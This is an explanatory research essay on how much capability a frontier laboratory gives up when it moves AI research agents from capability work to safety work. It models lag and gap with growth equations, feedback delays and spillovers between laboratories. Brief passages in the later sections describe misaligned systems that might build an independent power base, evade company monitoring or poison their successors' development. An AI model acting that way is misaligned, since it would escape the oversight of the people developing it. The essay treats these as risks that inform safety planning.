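# The capability cost of moving AI research agents to safety when each model speeds up the next

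## Research agents, safety work and two ways of being behind

An AI research agent is a running copy of an AI model that does research on its own, writing code, starting experiments, reading the results and choosing what to try next. Frontier laboratories, the companies that train the most capable models, use these agents to help build their next models. They can also assign the same agents to safety work, which aims at models that people can understand and control. An agent that spends a month on safety does nothing for the next model during that time, so the laboratory loses some progress. If each model helps to build its successor, the loss may continue after the agents return, because the laboratory then builds its next model with weaker help than it would otherwise have had.

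### What the agents do, and how a laboratory moves them

Building a model takes two overlapping jobs. Research scientists form hypotheses, design experiments, interpret odd results and decide which ideas get computing power. Research engineers write and debug the code for experiments, keep them from crashing, and build the simulated environments in which models train. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on an expert workshop held in July 2025, uses this division. At the workshop, an employee of a frontier company described using internal AI tools to generate around a thousand training environments, far more than he could have made himself. Agents have advanced furthest in engineering. In June 2026, Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* that its model Claude could solve loosely described engineering problems and could run a well-specified experiment at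 least as well as skilled people. People were still much better at choosing which problems are worth working on.

Capability work is any work that lets models do more, or do the same with less computing power, such as improving training algorithms and data or building new tools. Safety work includes developing methods to supervise models, contain them, and align them, which means training them towards the goals their developers intend.

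In April 2026 Anthropic published an experiment in which Claude-based agents did safety research on an open question, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score was the share of the gap closed between the weak supervisor's performance alone and the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23 percent of the gap in roughly a week. The agents designed every experiment themselves and closed 97 percent over 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of computing power. Anthropic adds that the result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models, and that people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules. So agents can be useful on a safety problem with a clear score, and a problem without one would be a harder test. This research could also advance capabilities, since a laboratory that can supervise strong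 models with weak ones might use the same method to train stronger models.

Moving agents to safety work is easier than moving people. A laboratory moving people has to find staff with the right training, whereas copies of one model all start with the same skills. The copies need new instructions, access to different code, and chips. A *diversion* moves a share d of the research agents from capability work to safety work for a limited time, such as a month. A *standing share* keeps some agents on safety work permanently.

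The effect also depends on chips, which agents need both to run and to do experiments. If the agents move to safety but the experiment chips stay with the capability teams, the diversion presumably slows capability work less than if both move. Removing a tenth of the agents may also reduce progress by less than a tenth. At Anthropic, human review of code has become a bottleneck, and employees working with Claude produce more ideas than the company has the capacity to pursue. Where reviewers or chips limit progress, some of the diverted agents would otherwise have been waiting for them.

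### Why a better model speeds up the next one, and what pulls the other way

Frontier companies use their own best models in research, often before releasing them, and each new generation can take over tasks that people used to do. This is already a feedback loop, though a weak one while people do most of the thinking. It strengthens as agents take over more of the work, because a software improvement then makes the research workforce larger or more skilled as well as improving the product.

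The workforce can grow very fast because the chips that train a model can afterwards run a great many copies of it. Tom Davidson, then a researcher at the funder Open Philanthropy, illustrated this in a talk at Anthropic in September 2023. He used a figure of 40 million forward passes a second (a forward pass is one run of the input through the model) and compared it with the hundreds of people then advancing the best systems at AI laboratories. Early systems might need a thousand passes to match one second of human thought, but the labour supply would still grow dramatically.

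Against this works the fact that ideas get harder to find. Researchers make the easy improvements first, and the next one takes more effort. Davidson's toy example sets the two forces against each other:

- One AI researcher writes three papers in three months, and the three papers double the efficiency with which the AI runs. The same chips now hold two researchers.
- If the next doubling takes four papers, the two researchers finish it in two months. Ideas have become harder to find and progress has still sped up.
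- If it takes eight papers, they need four months, and progress has slowed.

The dividing line is six papers, twice as many as before. More generally, progress speeds up as long as the effort per doubling grows more slowly than the workforce does. Growth economists summarize this with the returns to research (r), the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. Software efficiency (A) rises when better algorithms reduce the computing power a given capability requires. If r is above 1, progress by AI researchers alone accelerates.

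Progress accelerates, in the sense used here, when each capability gain of a given size, such as the jump from GPT-2 to GPT-3, takes less time than the last. *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) uses this definition and adds that no acceleration lasts, because returns eventually fall, r drops below 1, and progress slows, forming an S-curve. Nobody knows when that slowdown will begin. Experts at the workshop that Toner and colleagues describe disagreed about whether automated research would speed AI up or reach a plateau, and the organisers doubted that new data would settle the question, because the two camps start from different assumptions about how AI research works.

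### From Good's explosion to Davidson's takeoff

The idea is much older than research agents. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012) traces it to Alan Turing, who wrote in 1951 that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers". In a 1962 essay, the statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing on early computers, sketched how this might happen. He imagined building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, scaling it up to that of a human baby, educating it, teaching it how it was built and then asking it to design a larger and more economical machine. He thought an "explosive development in science" would follow.

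*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) gave the idea its lasting form. It defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design a better one, and Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion". The argument gives a good reason to expect a loop but no reason to expect the loop to be strong, since each improvement might make the next so much harder that the process dies out.

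*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2013), centers on how much further improvement an AI gets from reinvesting an improvement in itself. It starts from the first nuclear reactor, in Chicago in 1942. A reactor's chain reaction depends on k, the average number of new neutrons that one neutron leads to. The reaction grows if k is above 1 and fades if k is below 1. In Chicago k was 1.0006, and the neutron count doubled every two minutes. If the 0.6 percent of neutrons that arrived late had arrived promptly, the count would have doubled every tenth of a second with the same k. Yudkowsky did not mean the reactor as evidence about AI, but it does show that the speed of a feedback loop depends on its delay as well as its strength. In AI research, the *feedback delay* is the time between an advance and the better AI researcher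 that results from it.

Davidson put the loop into the growth models that economists already used. In his 2023 draft report on "takeoff", the climb from partly to fully capable AI, AI systems automate part of AI research long before they can do everything. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff*, he guessed that it would take about three years to go from AI that could readily do 20 percent of the economy's cognitive tasks to AI that could do all of them. He was far from sure, giving about a 15 percent chance that it would take less than one year and about a 40 percent chance that it would take more than five.

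In the talk at Anthropic later that year, Davidson discussed what a laboratory should do about it and proposed two warning signs. One was AI doubling the pace of software progress, so that three years' worth at the 2020–2023 rate arrives within 18 months. The other was AI completing a wide range of hard research tasks by itself. He said a laboratory that saw either sign should pause unless it had protections in place. One protection he listed was a commitment to use its abundant AI labour to reduce risk rather than to advance its own capabilities. He proposed this reallocation when no laboratory had agents good enough to reallocate, and he did not estimate how much it would slow a laboratory's capability progress. He did explain why people would worry about falling behind. A laboratory can roughly see how much computing power a rival is buying but not how fast the rival's software is improving,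 so if it moved its agents to safety it would have to guess how much its rivals were gaining.

### Lag and gap

Suppose a laboratory stops all capability work for one month and then resumes as before. There are two ways to measure how far behind it is, and the results can differ.

The *lag* is how far the laboratory is behind the path it would have followed without the diversion, measured in calendar time. The *gap* is the ratio of capability, or of software efficiency, between the undiverted and diverted paths on the same date.

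In this example, the first model generation takes six months and each later one takes 25 percent less time than the one before. This happens in Davidson's toy world if every generation doubles the AI workforce and the next one takes 1.5 times as much research, because 1.5 divided by 2 is 0.75. The table shows a one-month lag across the generations. Its last column assumes that each generation doubles software efficiency.

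| Generation under way | Time it takes | One-month lag, in generations | Gap in software efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 6 months | 0.17 | 1.12 |
| Fifth | 1.9 months | 0.53 | 1.44 |
| Ninth | 0.6 months | 1.7 | 3.2 |

The lag has stayed at one month while the distance in generations has grown tenfold. Nothing further went wrong at the laboratory after its month off. It follows the same path as before, one month late, but the path has become so steep that a month now covers more than a whole generation. (The third column divides one month by the length of the generation under way. Counting generation by generation changes the last figure slightly, because the lengths differ within the month.)

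The gaps in the table are about 2^(L/T), where L is the lag in months and T is the number of months software efficiency currently takes to double. If the lag stays at one month, the gap stays the same as long as T does, however long the race goes on. The gap widens if T shrinks and narrows if T grows.

In the talk, Davidson cited an estimate by the research group Epoch that training algorithms had been improving by 0.4 orders of magnitude a year. At that rate, a one-month lag creates a gap of about 8 percent. In the scenario that worried him, with software progress ten times faster, the same lag creates a gap of a factor of about 2.2.

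The same distinction appears in writing on economic growth. *The staggering welfare consequences of catch up growth* compares poor and rich economies to cyclists reaching a downhill stretch. The leader speeds up first, so a fixed gap in time becomes a growing gap in distance. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) makes the same point about national output. If the US economy is eight times the size of Britain's and both grow at the same exponential rate, it stays eight times the size. If growth feeds on itself so that larger economies grow faster, the US lead keeps widening. Laboratories differ from countries in many ways, but the same arithmetic applies. So does the main objection in the Forethought essay, that those behind can copy what those in front had to discover. Yudkowsky had used this objection to explain why the most knowledgeable nation does not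 pull ever further ahead, whereas early humans did pull away from chimpanzees, who could not copy their genes.

Two features of the model-generation example limit what we can conclude from it. Its generation times add up to 24 months, so it fits infinitely many generations into two years. Real progress can't keep accelerating like this, and the gap stops widening when the acceleration stops. The example also assumes that the laboratory's pace depends only on its own models, which is why the lag never shrinks. If new chips arrive on a fixed date regardless of the diversion, or if discoveries made elsewhere reach the laboratory, it may recover part of its lost month.

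Lead time determines which laboratory reaches a milestone first. A laboratory that is three months ahead and loses one month still arrives first, by two months, however large the capability gap has become. The capability gap matters more when models compete in a market or are used against each other in a cyberattack, because what counts then is how capable they are on the same day.

### The question, stated precisely

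A₀(t) is a laboratory's software efficiency at time t without the diversion, and A₁(t) is its efficiency with the diversion. The lag L is the number of months that satisfies A₁(t) = A₀(t − L), and the gap is the ratio A₀(t)/A₁(t). If a share d of the agents does safety work for some weeks and then returns to its earlier work, L and the gap might each fade, settle or grow over the following months and years. If the share is diverted permanently, the question is whether the laboratory falls steadily further behind.

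The undiverted path A₀ also represents a rival that starts level with the laboratory and keeps its course. A real rival might instead divert agents of its own, speed up because it sees an opening, or slow down because the laboratory did. Anthropic expects that a pause by one laboratory alone would mostly change who is in front, and says it would slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. The comparison with A₀ leaves out such reactions and any value of the safety work, so it measures only the capability that a laboratory gives up by its own decision.

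## What growth models say about a short diversion at one laboratory

The lag and the gap may fade, level off or grow, depending on how strongly a laboratory's existing software affects its speed. The growth economist Charles Jones introduced an equation for this relationship in 1995 to explain productivity growth in whole economies, and others have since applied it to computing hardware, agriculture and medicine. With one substitution, the equation describes a laboratory whose researchers are AI agents, and a few lines of algebra then give the capability lost to a diversion.

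### The growth equation, term by term

Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, write Jones's equation like this:

growth of A = θ · I^λ · A^(−β)

The left side is a proportional rate, such as 50 percent a year. On the right, I is the research effort at that moment, most simply the number of researchers, and θ is a constant for how productive the field is in general.

The parallel-work exponent λ accounts for the duplicated effort and the need for coordination when researchers work at the same time. At λ = 0.5, quadrupling the number of researchers doubles the speed of research, and halving the number cuts the speed by only 29 percent. The other exponent, β, describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.5, the same team achieves half its earlier growth rate once software has become four times as efficient.

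In Jones's setting the researchers are people, and their number doesn't depend directly on A. For AI agents it does. The number of agents a laboratory can run is roughly its computing power K times its software efficiency A, because more efficient software fits more agents onto the same chips. If a share s = 1 − d of them works on capabilities, research effort is sKA, and the equation becomes

growth of A = θ · (sKA)^λ · A^(−β)

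Better software now speeds research up by enlarging the workforce (the exponent λ) and slows it down by using up the easy ideas (the exponent −β).

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, use the same equation for fully automated research and interpret A in two ways. If software improvements reduce the compute needed to run models, effort rises in proportion to A, as above. If they reduce the compute needed to train models, the laboratory gets more capable agents instead of more agents, and the proportionality is an assumption, which Chan and colleagues call "potentially questionable". Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, makes the same substitution and points out that it describes more an explosion of labour than of intelligence. He treats it as something of a lower bound, since agents could also work on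 making themselves smarter.

The returns to research r, which the previous section defined as doublings of software efficiency per doubling of cumulative effort, equal λ/β. To see why, suppose research effort doubles every year and A grows at a steady rate. The growth rate can only stay steady if I^λ rises exactly as fast as A^β, so A has to double λ/β times a year. Cumulative effort also doubles once a year in this case, and the two definitions agree. (Ord uses the letter r for a different quantity, 1 + λ − β, which is above 1 in exactly the same cases.)

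With K and s fixed, the growth rate is a constant times A^(λ−β), so each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^(λ−β). If λ is larger than β, which is the same as r being above 1, progress speeds up.

The size of λ also matters, because λ − β equals λ(1 − 1/r). In the earlier example, each model generation took 75 percent as long as the one before, which corresponds to an r of about 1.7 if λ is 1. The acceleration is much gentler with r = 1.2 and λ = 0.5, where each doubling takes 94 percent as long as the last.

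### The condition for self-sustaining acceleration

A laboratory today still has human researchers, and its agents need chips for experiments as well as chips to run on. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, state a condition that allows for this. They use elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage by which one quantity rises when another rises by 1 percent. Progress in software is self-sustaining in their sense if the product of three of them is above 1:

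- the return to research, which is the growth of software efficiency per unit of growth in research effort;
- the response of research effort to more capable models;
- the response of model capability to more efficient software.

The product measures how much further improvement results when an improvement goes once around the loop. When software becomes 1 percent more efficient, models become more capable and add to research effort, which improves the software again. If this second improvement is more than 1 percent, the growth rate rises. If it is exactly 1 percent, growth is exponential, and if it is less, growth slows toward zero.

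In the equation for a fully automated laboratory, the first of these elasticities is λ/β, or r. The other two multiply to 1 because, with K fixed, a 1 percent rise in A increases the number of effective agents by 1 percent. So the condition reduces to r > 1.

The threshold for r is higher before full automation. If people and experiments supply so much of the research that 1 percent better software adds only half a percent to total effort, r has to be above 2. Cunningham and colleagues estimate very roughly that today's feedback is below the threshold. In a note published by the evaluation group METR, two of the co-authors call the calibration "very loose" and say the effect of better models on algorithmic progress is the most uncertain link.

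The condition can also hold for a while and then fail. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of low-level code that already runs at 50 percent of its possible efficiency. Agents could improve it very quickly, but only by a factor of two. They expect AI to help with some parts of model training more than others, which would produce growth spurts that stall when the remaining parts limit overall progress. In the examples below, a single value of r therefore describes only one stretch of progress.

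### Why the lag stops growing when the agents return

The lag follows from the equation by algebra. It is a worked result, with no measurement behind it.

During the diversion, s falls from 1 to 1 − d. At every level of A the laboratory now improves its software at (1 − d)^λ times its normal speed. It passes through the same levels of software efficiency in the same order, only more slowly. In D months it gets as far as it would normally have got in D(1 − d)^λ months, so at the end of the diversion it is behind by

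L = D · (1 − (1 − d)^λ)

When the agents return, s is 1 again, and the laboratory has the software it would have had L months earlier without the diversion. Because K is fixed, it also has the same chips, so its software follows the path it would have taken without the diversion, L months late. The lag stays at L. The formula doesn't include r or β, so this holds whether progress is accelerating, steady or slowing.

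The lag does not grow, even though the laboratory builds its next model with weaker agents than it would otherwise have had. Those agents are as good as the ones it would have used L months earlier, when it would have made the same step in the same time. The gap in capability can still compound while the lag stays the same.

If a laboratory moves half its agents to safety work for three months and λ = 0.5, it works at 71 percent of its normal speed and falls 27 days behind. Moving a tenth of the agents for the same period would put it less than five days behind. If researchers didn't get in each other's way at all (λ = 1), moving half of them would put it 46 days behind.

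If λ is below 1, the last agents added to a project contribute the least, so a diversion causes a shorter lag when it is spread out. Diverting all the agents for six weeks causes a lag of 46 days. Diverting half of them for three months takes the same total agent time but causes a lag of 27 days, and diverting a tenth of them for 15 months causes a lag of 23 days.

The result doesn't depend on the exact form of the growth equation either. Ord considers the general case in which the speed of progress is any function of A, and he shows that some of these functions give faster-than-exponential growth without reaching infinity in finite time. Whatever the function, a laboratory that returns to full speed follows its old path L months late, provided its speed depends on A and on nothing else that the diversion or the calendar has changed. A half-finished training run, a rival's discovery or a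 drop in revenue would break this assumption. So would a delay between an improvement and the better research it makes possible, which *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) includes in its model. The next section covers these cases.

The size of L, however, depends on how much of the research the agents do. Suppose effort is the product of agents and everything else (human researchers and chips for experiments), each raised to the power of one half. If half the agents leave, the lag is 15 days, compared with 27 if half of everything else leaves too. This roughly quantifies the earlier point that a diversion delays capability research less when the experiment chips stay with the capability teams.

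The loss of capability could be much smaller than that. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates how easily research labour can replace computing power in AI research. The two are strong substitutes in its baseline model, but strong complements in a second model that allows for frontier experiments needing ever more chips, so more labour alone achieves little there. If the second model is right and a laboratory already has more agents than its experiments can use, moving some of them to safety would barely slow capabilities research, as long as that research keeps its chips. But in that case AI researchers alone also couldn't accelerate progress for long, so the widening gap that makes people worry about a diversion wouldn't develop.

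### How the gap behaves

Once the agents return to capability research, the gap on any date is A₀(t)/A₀(t − L), the factor by which the undiverted path has improved over the last L months. If r is above 1, growth speeds up and the gap widens, as in the earlier example. The gap stays constant if r = 1 and shrinks if r is below 1.

For the 27-day case, suppose A grows at first by 6 log units a year. One log unit is a factor of e, about 2.7, so A grows by a factor of about 400 a year, or doubles every six weeks. This is within the ballpark doubling time of "a month or two" that Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) gives for the period just after full automation. It is much faster than the recent pace, for which Cunningham and colleagues use a tripling each year, or 1.1 log units.

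The table gives the gap for three values of r, again with half the agents diverted for the first three months and λ = 0.5.

| Time since the diversion began | r = 0.8 | r = 1 | r = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months (agents return) | 1.46 | 1.55 | 1.6 |
| 12 months | 1.29 | 1.55 | 2.3 |
| 18 months | 1.23 | 1.55 | 5.2 |
| 21 months | 1.21 | 1.55 | 22 |

The laboratory is 27 days behind in every row from the third month on. Estimates of r from historical data are too uncertain to rule out any of the three columns.

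A ratio of software efficiencies can be converted into points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), Epoch AI's single score for each model, which combines results from many benchmarks. According to Cunningham and colleagues, one natural log unit of training compute has corresponded to about 6.5 points, and they assume the same is true of software efficiency. A 1.55-fold gap is then about 3 points, and a 5.2-fold gap about 11. For comparison, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7. The conversion may overstate the leader's advantage in some areas, because Cunningham and colleagues warn that software could improve faster at the skills needed for AI research than at others.

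The late figures for r = 1.2 need a different kind of caution, because A on the undiverted path becomes infinite at two years. That path is A = (1 − t/2)^(−12), with t in years and A starting at 1. A reaches about 4,100 after one year, 17 million after 18 months and 69 billion after 21 months. The gap also becomes infinite at two years, because A on the diverted path stays finite for another 27 days.

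The literal infinity will not happen. Ord doubts that anyone working in the field believes in it, and he treats it as a sign that some unmodelled limit must take over before the predicted date. Chan and colleagues give two reasons to expect such a limit. Some problems have to be solved in sequence, and hardware can only run so fast. They add that economists have validated such equations against growth of a few percent a year, but here the equations are applied to software that doubles every few weeks or days.

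Of the column's results, only the widening of the gap holds up, and only while r stays above 1. The gap can never exceed what the undiverted path gains in its fastest 27 days. For the gap to reach 22, software would have to double every six days for about a month. If the acceleration instead stopped at the level of software reached after 18 months, and growth continued at that speed, the gap would settle at 5.8. The gap would narrow once r fell below 1, and it would close if both paths eventually reached the same physical ceiling.

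Progress can be fast even while the gap shrinks. In the r = 0.8 column, software efficiency still improves 88-fold in the first year. Forethought gives a similar example with r = 0.7 and a first doubling that takes one month. The next four doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so software improves about 30-fold in a bit under a year, even though each doubling takes longer than the last.

Forethought suggests that people might hold progress near a constant rate by putting up barriers when it moves too fast and removing them when it moves too slowly, much as governments did with lockdowns during the COVID pandemic. Growth could then resemble the case of exactly r = 1, which Forethought agrees seems unlikely at first sight. Under such a policy, a diversion would leave a constant gap whatever the underlying r.

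Ord warns that in the accelerating case, the gap between a leader and a rival a few months behind widens, making a winner-take-all outcome more likely. A laboratory that diverts agents puts itself in that rival's position, but 27 days behind rather than a few months.

### Keeping a standing share on safety

With a standing share, the agents stay on safety permanently, so the formula for L applies with D replaced by all the time that has passed. With 10 percent of agents on safety and λ = 0.5, the laboratory works at 95 percent of its normal speed, and its lag grows by 19 days a year. After about 17 months, the lag equals the one from the three-month diversion of half the agents, and it keeps growing.

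The gap then depends on r. At r = 1 and the same starting speed, it is 1.36 after one year and 1.85 after two, and it keeps growing exponentially. At r = 1.2, it reaches 5.6 after 18 months.

If r is below 1, the laboratory keeps falling further behind in time, but the gap in software efficiency has a ceiling. Growth is slowing, so each extra day of lag corresponds to a smaller difference in efficiency. The ceiling, as a ratio of efficiency without the diversion to efficiency with it, is (1 − d)^(−r/(1−r)). With a tenth of the agents diverted and r = 0.8, this is 1.52. A laboratory that expects diminishing returns this strong could therefore promise 10 percent of its agents to safety indefinitely, and its undiverted path would never be more than about 50 percent ahead in software efficiency. If growth is accelerating, the gap has no such limit until the acceleration ends.

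### Diverting early or late

If computing power is fixed, the timing of a diversion doesn't change its effect on capability. Moving half the agents to safety for three months causes the same lag whether it happens this year or next, and the capability gap is the same on any date after both. But computing power isn't fixed. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the total stock of AI chips grows by a factor of about 3.3 each year.

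If a laboratory's own stock of chips grows at that rate regardless of the diversion, its lag shrinks. The diversion leaves the laboratory short by a fixed amount of research, which takes fewer days to do as chips accumulate. Research per day scales with K^λ, which at λ = 0.5 grows by a factor of 1.8 a year, so the lag halves in about 14 months. A lag of 27 days falls to 15 after one year and 8 after two.

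The additional chips speed up the undiverted path just as much, so a shorter lag does not by itself mean that the laboratory is catching up in capability. At r = 1 the two effects cancel exactly, and the capability gap stays the same while the lag halves. At r = 1.2 the gap widens sooner because the whole process runs faster, and the infinity in the example moves from 24 months to 16. Growing computing power therefore helps a laboratory reach a milestone on time, but it helps the laboratory's models match a rival's on the same day only if r is below 1.

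Still, an earlier diversion leaves a shorter lag on any fixed future date. A diversion this year leaves a lag 55 percent as long as the same diversion would leave if made next year.

The case for waiting is that later agents get much more done. Chan and colleagues calculate that, with full automation, even the current pace of efficiency improvements would enlarge the automated research workforce 100-fold within months or years, whereas the number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much. In the worked example with r = 1, the workforce grows about 400-fold in a year on fixed chips. If parallel work has the same diminishing returns in safety research as in capability research, a day of safety work at the end of that year achieves 20 times as much as a day at the start, which far outweighs a lag that is 1.8 times as long. The gain is 9-fold for r = 0.8 and 64-fold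 for r = 1.2.

The weakest point of this comparison is probably that it gives a unit of safety work the same value whenever it is done. There is a reasonable argument that safety work is needed most when AI systems are mildly to moderately superhuman, because the systems are already dangerous and the methods for aligning them are still immature. Systems about as capable as people have few ways to cause a catastrophe by themselves. They would find it hard to build an independent base of power or run a rival research laboratory, and the companies running them would be watching for attempts. By the time systems are vastly superhuman, researchers (mostly AI ones by then) will have had long practice at aligning dangerous systems, and safe designs may require few extra resources.

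That is also when automated capability research could most easily outpace automated safety research. Capability work has clearer scores for agents to optimize, and good safety work may need a kind of philosophical judgement that agents develop later. These claims are not based on measurements, and someone who expects the first human-level systems to be hard to contain would put the peak earlier.

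If the argument is right, the best time for a large diversion is shortly before or during that peak, but under the growth equation this period could be short. In the r = 1.2 example, the first thousandfold improvement in software takes ten and a half months, the second takes six and the third a little over three. If a laboratory waits for the most productive agents, a three-month safety project could last almost as long as a thousandfold improvement in software.

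Waiting has two other problems. The extra safety research that later agents do each day is of little use if nobody can check that it is trustworthy, and Chan and colleagues report that recent generations of systems have become harder to oversee. They also warn that misaligned systems could "poison" the development of their successors.

The second problem is that a plan to divert agents "when it matters" gets harder to keep as that time approaches. In the accelerating example, a 27-day lag produces a gap of 1.6 if the diversion ends after three months and 5.2 if it ends after 18 months. Both choices leave the laboratory in the same place later on, but whoever has to approve the late diversion faces a far larger immediate loss.

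A laboratory could therefore assign early agents to safety problems that take a long time however many agents work on them, and to building the tests and scoring methods that later agents would need to do safety research at all. This would set capabilities back only a little, since the early lag shrinks as chips arrive. The larger diversion could wait for the stronger agents, provided the early work has made it possible to check their results.

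### When safety work also helps capabilities

The analysis so far assumes that the diverted agents contribute nothing to the next model. Some safety research does contribute, and the method Anthropic's agents worked on, supervising strong models with weak ones, may be an example. There are three ways to include this contribution in the equation, and they give quite different results.

The simplest approach is to count part of the safety work as capability work. If a fifth of the diverted agents' work is as useful for capabilities as their old work, the share s during the diversion is 0.6 instead of 0.5, and the lag falls from 27 days to 21. If half is as useful, the lag falls to 12 days.

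Alternatively, the project might produce one improvement that immediately raises software efficiency. To cancel the diversion completely, that improvement must be as large as the gap on the day it arrives. At the end of the three months, with r = 1, the gap is a factor of 1.55, which is a lot to expect from a by-product.

A lasting gain in research speed is more promising. Suppose the safety work makes agents more reliable, so that researchers spend less time finding and undoing the agents' mistakes, and research runs 5 percent faster from then on. The laboratory recovers its 27 days in about 18 months and is ahead after that. But a safety measure could equally slow research by 5 percent, for example by requiring an extra review of everything the agents write. That would delay the laboratory by 18 days a year for as long as the measure stayed in place, almost the same as keeping a tenth of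 the agents on safety permanently.

Such gains reduce the lag only if the laboratory would have missed them or put them off without the diversion. If a piece of safety research sped up progress enough to make up for the capability work it displaced, the capability teams would have had good reason to do it anyway. Its gains would then already be part of the undiverted path A₀.

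## How training cycles, shared discoveries and revenue change the gap

In the growth equation for a single laboratory, the lag stays constant after a diversion because the laboratory's speed depends only on the software it has that day. Real laboratories have to wait for an advance to produce a better model. They also learn from each other and buy chips with money from customers and investors.

### How the feedback delay limits the gap

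Mikhail Burtsev, of the London Institute for Mathematical Sciences, includes the waiting time in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* and works out what happens to a small disturbance. For a diversion, the disturbance is the shortfall ξ, the natural logarithm of the gap. A gap of 1.1 is a shortfall of about 0.1, and a gap of 1.55 is a shortfall of 0.44. When the shortfall doubles, the gap squares. Burtsev's equation is:

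change in ξ(t) per year = −vσ · ξ(t) + vg · ξ(t − τ)

Here v is the speed of progress in log units a year, and τ is the feedback delay. The first term narrows the gap because research gets harder as capability rises, at a rate σ, so a laboratory that is behind still has easier improvements ahead of it. The second term widens the gap because a more capable model raises research productivity, by an amount g, and a laboratory with weaker models gets less of this help. The second term uses the shortfall from τ ago because today's agents come from research done then.

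Burtsev calls the ratio g/σ the recursive reproduction number, R. A small disturbance grows from one development cycle to the next if R is above 1 and fades if R is below 1. In the growth equation for a fully automated laboratory, g is λ and σ is β, so R equals r, the returns to research. R is lower where review and testing slow the agents' work, because g includes only the part of the potential gain that reaches the next model.

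The delay limits how fast the gap can widen. If research is extremely fast, the two terms have time to balance before the agents improve again, and they balance when today's shortfall is R times the shortfall one delay ago. The shortfall can therefore grow by at most a factor of R per delay, a rate of ln(R)/τ, which a laboratory approaches as its research gets faster. With R = 1.5 and a delay of half a year, the shortfall takes at least 10 months to double. The table gives the shortest possible doubling time for other values.

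| Feedback delay | R = 1.2 | R = 1.5 | R = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 3.8 months | 1.7 months | 1 month |
| 3 months | 11 months | 5 months | 3 months |
| 6 months | 23 months | 10 months | 6 months |
| 12 months | 46 months | 21 months | 12 months |

At moderate speeds, the shortfall grows much more slowly than this. With R = 1.5, λ = 0.5 and a half-year delay, the shortfall doubles in about five years if software efficiency triples each year, as it has recently. At 6 log units a year, the pace in the earlier worked example, it doubles in about 20 months.

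The ceiling changes the most extreme result of the one-laboratory model. With r = 1.2 and no delay, the gap was 1.6 when the agents returned, reached 22 a year and a half later, and then grew to infinity. With a half-year delay, only three delays fit into that year and a half, so the gap could reach at most 2.3.

Ord reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. He calls the time each round of the loop takes the generation time, and he shows that if it has any lower limit above zero, growth cannot become infinite in finite time, however large the improvement in each round. He thinks it highly unlikely that laboratories could bring the generation time arbitrarily close to zero. More efficient algorithms might make each training run shorter than the last for a while, but he expects the runs to stop getting shorter at some fixed minimum.

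How tight the ceiling is depends on a delay for which Burtsev chose a plausible value but did not measure it. A single value may not be enough, because the loops Ord lists include both agents that improve the next model's pretraining and agents that improve their own harness, the software that gives a model tools and memory. A better harness can presumably reach every agent within days, while better pretraining has to wait for a new model. If most of the gains come through harnesses, the first row of the table is closer to the truth than the third. In Burtsev's model, a new architecture can also raise R again after it has fallen.

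The delay also lets a laboratory recover part of its lag. This follows from Burtsev's equation, although he does not derive it. Suppose the agents return after three months and the delay is six months. The laboratory is still using models based on research from before the diversion, so they are as good as they would have been without it, and the next improvements are slightly easier to find. The lag therefore shrinks until the missing research results in a weaker model. At r = 1, the lag eventually settles at L/(1 + vβτ). With λ = 0.5 and growth of 6 log units a year, the 27-day lag from diverting half the agents for three months falls to about 11 days, and the gap settles at 1.2 instead of 1.55. At the recent pace of progress, about 21 days of lag remain.

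This calculation treats improvements as a steady flow, but large models come from separate training runs. If a laboratory starts a run every six months and is 27 days behind, it can start the next one 27 days late. Or it can start on time and keep its release date, but with a weaker model that lacks the last 27 days' worth of improvements, about 15 percent of what it would have added since the previous run. Those improvements then go into the following run, six months later.

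### Two laboratories that learn from each other

Burtsev extends his equation to several laboratories by arranging the links between them in a matrix K. The entry K_ij is the boost that an advance at laboratory j gives to research at laboratory i, divided by the rate at which research at i gets harder. The diagonal entries are the laboratories' own values of R, and the rest are spillovers.

The whole field becomes self-amplifying when the matrix's largest eigenvalue (its spectral radius) is above 1. This can happen even if every laboratory's own R is below 1, because an advance at one laboratory may improve the tools of another, whose discoveries then help the first.

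Burtsev does not calculate what happens to the distance between two laboratories, but his equation gives the answer in a few lines. Suppose the two have the same speed, hardening and delay, with feedback a inside each laboratory and b from each to the other. Their shortfalls, compared with a world in which neither diverts any agents, are ξ₁ and ξ₂. Adding their equations gives one for the sum S = ξ₁ + ξ₂, and subtracting them gives one for the difference D = ξ₁ − ξ₂:

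change in S per year = vσ · [(a + b) · S(t − τ) − S(t)]

change in D per year = vσ · [(a − b) · D(t − τ) − D(t)]

Both have the same form as the equation for one laboratory, with a + b or a − b in place of R. So the field as a whole accelerates when a + b is above 1, but the gap between the two laboratories grows only when a − b is above 1.

With a = 0.9 and b = 0.3, a + b is 1.2 and a − b is 0.6, so the field takes off while the gap between the laboratories closes. At 6 log units a year, with β = 0.5 and a half-year delay, the difference between their shortfalls halves about every 14 months. At the recent pace of progress, each halving takes nearly four years, so spillovers of this size would do little to help a laboratory worried about the next few months.

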